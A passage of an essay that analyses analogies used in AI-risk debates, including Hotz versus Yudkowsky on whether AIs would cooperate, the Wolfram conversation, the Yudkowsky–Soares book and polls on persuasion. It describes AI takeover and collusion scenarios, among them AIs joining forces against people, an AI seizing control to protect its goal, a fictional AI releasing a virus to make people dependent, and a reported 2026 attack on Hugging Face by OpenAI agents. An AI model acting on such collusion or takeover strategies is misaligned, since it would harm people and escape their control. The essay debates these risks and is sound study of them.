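Hotz framed the question of whether two AIs would cooperate as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. For example, each AI might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a post the next day, Hotz said he was 99 percent sure that two complex systems in the real world could not overcome the temptation to betray.

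He mentioned that MIRI's researchers had found a way around it for simple programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise betrays. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows how two such programs can cooperate despite the apparent circularity. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". A proof of it would give each program the proof it needs, so both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. Against a program that always betrays, a program using this rule finds no such proof, so it betrays too.

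Hotz objected that he would never show his source code to someone he was negotiating with, and that practical AI systems couldn't prove such things about each other. This is why his post begins with a different crux from the one he announced in the debate: whether AIs will look like formal systems or like "inscrutable weight matrices". He expects the second, more or less forever, which would make such proofs infeasible. Yudkowsky had said in the debate that he didn't expect superintelligences to look like that. So they disagreed about cooperation partly because they disagreed about how future AIs will be built.

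The AIs may not need a proof. Suppose each AI expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability *q*. Cooperating then earns 3*q* points on average, and betraying earns 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. This assumes that the likely match is a reason to cooperate, which decision theorists dispute. Copies of one system might easily be that similar, but rivals with different designs might not. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 divided up the work without proving anything about each other, but they had similar aims, so they are weak evidence about how rivals would behave.

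A crux also has to matter to the conclusion. With a few minutes left, Patel asked why any of this would save us even if Hotz was right. Hotz had already described how factions of AIs might join forces against another and divide its resources. That is a form of cooperation, and they could easily do the same to people next.

Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on the AIs cooperating either. In his closing argument, he compared plans to play superintelligences off against each other to perpetual motion machines. Inventors keep adding gears until they can no longer see the flaw, but one simple principle rules out all their designs. His principle was that if none of the AIs wants people to live happily, no arrangement of them will produce that result.

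This comparison came closer to the real disagreement than the suns did. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy for well over a century, but nobody has shown that every superintelligence would be indifferent to people. Hotz could have asked for evidence of that, but the debate was nearly over by then.

Listeners came away with different ideas of what the dispute had been. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* complains that the speakers passed too quickly over whether AI would improve suddenly. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, was "not too clear" on what Hotz was arguing and reconstructs two arguments for him, that people will have time to adjust and that an AI has no reason to develop goals that conflict with ours. Neither is about cooperation between AIs. Yet Miessler reused the analogy of the suns, adding that without AI allies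 people would be an ant colony facing a sun.

### Four hours with Wolfram

Yudkowsky's 2024 conversation with Wolfram lasted nearly three times as long. Two listeners thought it got better but disagreed about when. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* places the change somewhere in the second hour, after a frustrating first one. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) says the two "find one another by the 4th hour". The chapter list from Machine Learning Street Talk is compatible with both accounts, with a chapter on AI motivation about an hour and a half in and a long run of chapters on goals starting at two hours and 50 minutes.

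The first listener thought the conversation improved when Wolfram began to ask how small accidents in training could lead to unwanted behaviour later. Until then, he had often answered claims about danger by asking what words such as "wanting" and "bad" meant. He then worked through the argument himself, starting with unintended subgoals and arriving at his disagreement with Yudkowsky over whether an arbitrary goal is usually lethal.

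The two men seem to have found their disagreement by discussing how training works, not by trading analogies. Only one chapter title mentions analogies, between AI risk and biological systems, and that chapter starts after almost four hours and lasts about 13 minutes. Chapter titles are a crude guide, since both men surely made comparisons elsewhere. But the chapters on goals come first, so the biological comparisons in that later chapter can't have helped them find the disagreement.

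Two of Yudkowsky's comparisons from around this time express how urgent the problem feels to someone who is already convinced, but they probably couldn't have helped Wolfram see the danger. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky complaining, near the end, that he was saying the forest was on fire and Wolfram wanted to define fire. MIRI's (2025) notice of the episode quotes him objecting to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. Anyone can see a forest fire and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but Wolfram was still asking for the equivalent of that calculation for AI.

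The first listener already expected AI to kill everyone, but after four hours still couldn't explain why almost any goal would make an AI dangerous. The comments below the post made some progress by discussing why an AI that could copy a strawberry cell by cell would also destroy the world. Someone replied that the job might take decades of new technology, and a nuclear war could ruin the work in the meantime, so the AI might do best to take over first. The listener thought it would be easier to disable the bombs. The other commenter answered that governments would repair them or build more from their stocks of uranium, so the AI would have to guard every stockpile and mine, which is close to taking over the world.

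Each reply in that exchange answered the one before it, and a reader can see that the listener and the commenter disagree specifically about how easily an AI could remove one obstacle. They did not settle the matter, and the listener thought the commenter wasn't being creative enough.

Good conversations of this kind may need a lot of time. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* suggests that the material on computation and AI risk would fit into about 2,000 words. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, that is 13 minutes of talk, or about 5 percent of the episode. The first listener admitted that the detours may have been necessary to get that far.

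### The parables in the book

Yudkowsky and Soares used even more stories in their 2025 book, where they had no opponent to interrupt them. According to Barnett and colleagues, nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and one of the book's three parts is about a fictional AI named Sable. The chapter on goals includes a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Mink.

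Barnett and colleagues say it is hard to reply to something that is "more of an extended metaphor than an argument", because its premises are never stated clearly. Their complaint is fair, since a critic who attacks a detail of the story may be told it was only an illustration, even though readers who enjoy the story may take it as proof. Readers can also draw opposite lessons from the same example, as they did with sucralose.

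Still, Barnett and colleagues found enough of an argument to summarise the book's thesis in two sentences and explain why they thought evolution was a poor match for AI training. The evolution comparison helped by giving them something specific to disagree with. They also made many comparisons of their own, including the coworker's cookies, Microsoft and genetically enhanced humans. The last is easy to argue with because they state its assumption that AI will become powerful gradually.

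The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by someone who agrees with about half of the book, is more favourable to the stories. In the Sable story, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people turn to the AI for cures. The reviewer recommends the book to readers who doubt that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The reviewer, a parent, had never doubted it because of experience with small children. They lie to one parent about what the other said, without realising that parents can text each other. They are amazed when a parent sees glue on the floor and on their hands and works out what happened.

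The reviewer prefers the comparison to a parent and child over the book's examples of old armies and other species. It improves on the ant analogy by showing a large gap in ability without suggesting indifference, since the parent in the story loves the child. A listener who accepts it agrees only that people probably couldn't outwit a superintelligence, and can still ask what goals it would have.

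The reviewer also identifies two premises that the book relies on but barely defends: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is over the first premise, because many people imagine a much better version of ChatGPT rather than a rival. Chess engines, apes and aliens all have goals from the start, so comparing AI to them assumes this premise instead of defending it. Reading the book left the reviewer just as uncertain as before about whether developers could safely shape an AI's wants.

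### Do the arguments persuade people?

Chris Leong defends analogies by arguing that most people need something concrete, which is a claim about persuasion. Two surveys are relevant to that claim, though neither compares the four analogies with plain explanations.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it largely powerless, read one argument, and then estimated again. In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percent.

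That effect is small and may be partly due to chance. About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to move either way, a difference that large would turn up about 7 percent of the time. The pollsters also included a control text, framed as an argument for danger, that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst texts at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling.

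Most of the texts were not analogies. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents its argument about competent agents as a chain of steps: people build AIs that pursue goals, fail to give those goals the right content, make the AIs highly capable, and so lose control of the future. The "second species" argument, which is based on human dominance over other animals, is closest to the chimpanzee comparison. It did worse at raising estimates than the arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand. With only about 45 people per text, though, the ranking is unreliable.

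The result was clearer in an early round, when the pollsters listed counterarguments below each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. This suggests that seeing an objection affects people, perhaps more than which argument they read. A podcast listener who hears one memorable comparison and no reply is like the people in the main poll, who saw no counterarguments.

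A public event had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Soares spoke about the book. He talked for 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and objections for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

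| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| a moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| a great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved furthest, which fits Leong's view. They also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But the same pattern would appear if newcomers were less able to spot weaknesses in what they heard, or if the experts had already heard it. The expert figure depends on only two people who lowered their estimates.

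The survey also had no control group, and one of its authors was the speaker whose talk it measured. People who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, even though they answered anonymously. The results also don't separate the effect of an analogy from that of the rest of the hour. For example, Kestin had asked whether training on human writing might make language models easier to align, and the authors suggest that this question may have affected the experts more than other people.

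*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people read more about them. The survey's author notes that we lack data on which arguments experts find most plausible.

A more useful experiment would give people the same claim in different forms. One group could read that a capable mind might hide its motives, another could read the claim with Cotra's chimpanzee analogy, and a third could read it with the chimpanzee analogy followed by the golden retriever one. Researchers could then ask people to give a probability, explain the claim, and name a relevant difference between the animal and an AI. If an analogy raised people's estimates but they couldn't explain the claim, it would have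 persuaded them without helping them understand.

### Analogies that reach lawmakers

A comparison can influence laws even if it fails to settle a debate. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 things people have compared AI to, including a black box, a companion and electricity. The list also includes aliens, animals and evolutionary processes, but not chess engines.

The review describes how comparisons can affect a technology from its invention to its treatment in court. Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" may have helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its early model. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison of machines with minds, which turned researchers away from building machines that think. Lawmakers who treat AI as a product may rely on product safety rules that miss dangers arising while a company is still developing a system.

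These are mostly historical cases, in which many other things were happening. The review cites one experiment, from 2011, in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups preferred policing and punishment, but the majority was larger among those who read about a beast. Those who read about a virus gave more weight to measures like those used in public health.

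An analogy that supports a factual claim can fail, though the review argues that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true of an analogy used to name a technology. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of existing pictures. Critics replied that such a program is more like an art inspector who measures every picture in great detail and keeps the measurements. The comparisons differ on whether the programs contain copies, which engineers can investigate. The second analogy helped because it changed the one feature in dispute.

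### What to listen for

An analogy is probably helping if the opponent can restate it in a way its user accepts, and then say which difference between the two cases would make it fail. After Yudkowsky brought up the suns, Hotz could have said, "You think people can't combine their abilities well enough to match these AIs, and that the AIs will act together. I doubt the AIs will act together." The two could then have discussed how future AIs might come to trust each other. Wolfram did something like this when he restated Yudkowsky's worry in terms of accidents in training.

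When each side answers a comparison with a new one, the disagreement usually stays hidden. For example, the debate moves from ants to Jupiter, then to how much computing power humans have. Another bad sign is a long argument about the thing AI is being compared to, such as how dragons would behave once they grew up, because winning that argument may not tell anyone anything about AI. It is also a bad sign when the person using a comparison doesn't care if it fails. Yudkowsky told Hotz several times that they disagreed about sudden improvement but that his own conclusion didn't depend on it, and Hotz kept attacking the idea anyway.

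Miessler suggests that debaters find a disagreement, state their positions on it, listen to the rebuttal, and decide whether they have resolved it before going on to the next one. He complains that they instead produce "39 different versions" of their positions. A moderator can help most at the decision step, by asking each speaker, "If you turned out to be wrong about this, would you change your mind about doom?" Patel asked Hotz something close to that after 87 minutes, but it would have been more useful after 28, when Hotz first asked why the AIs would work together.
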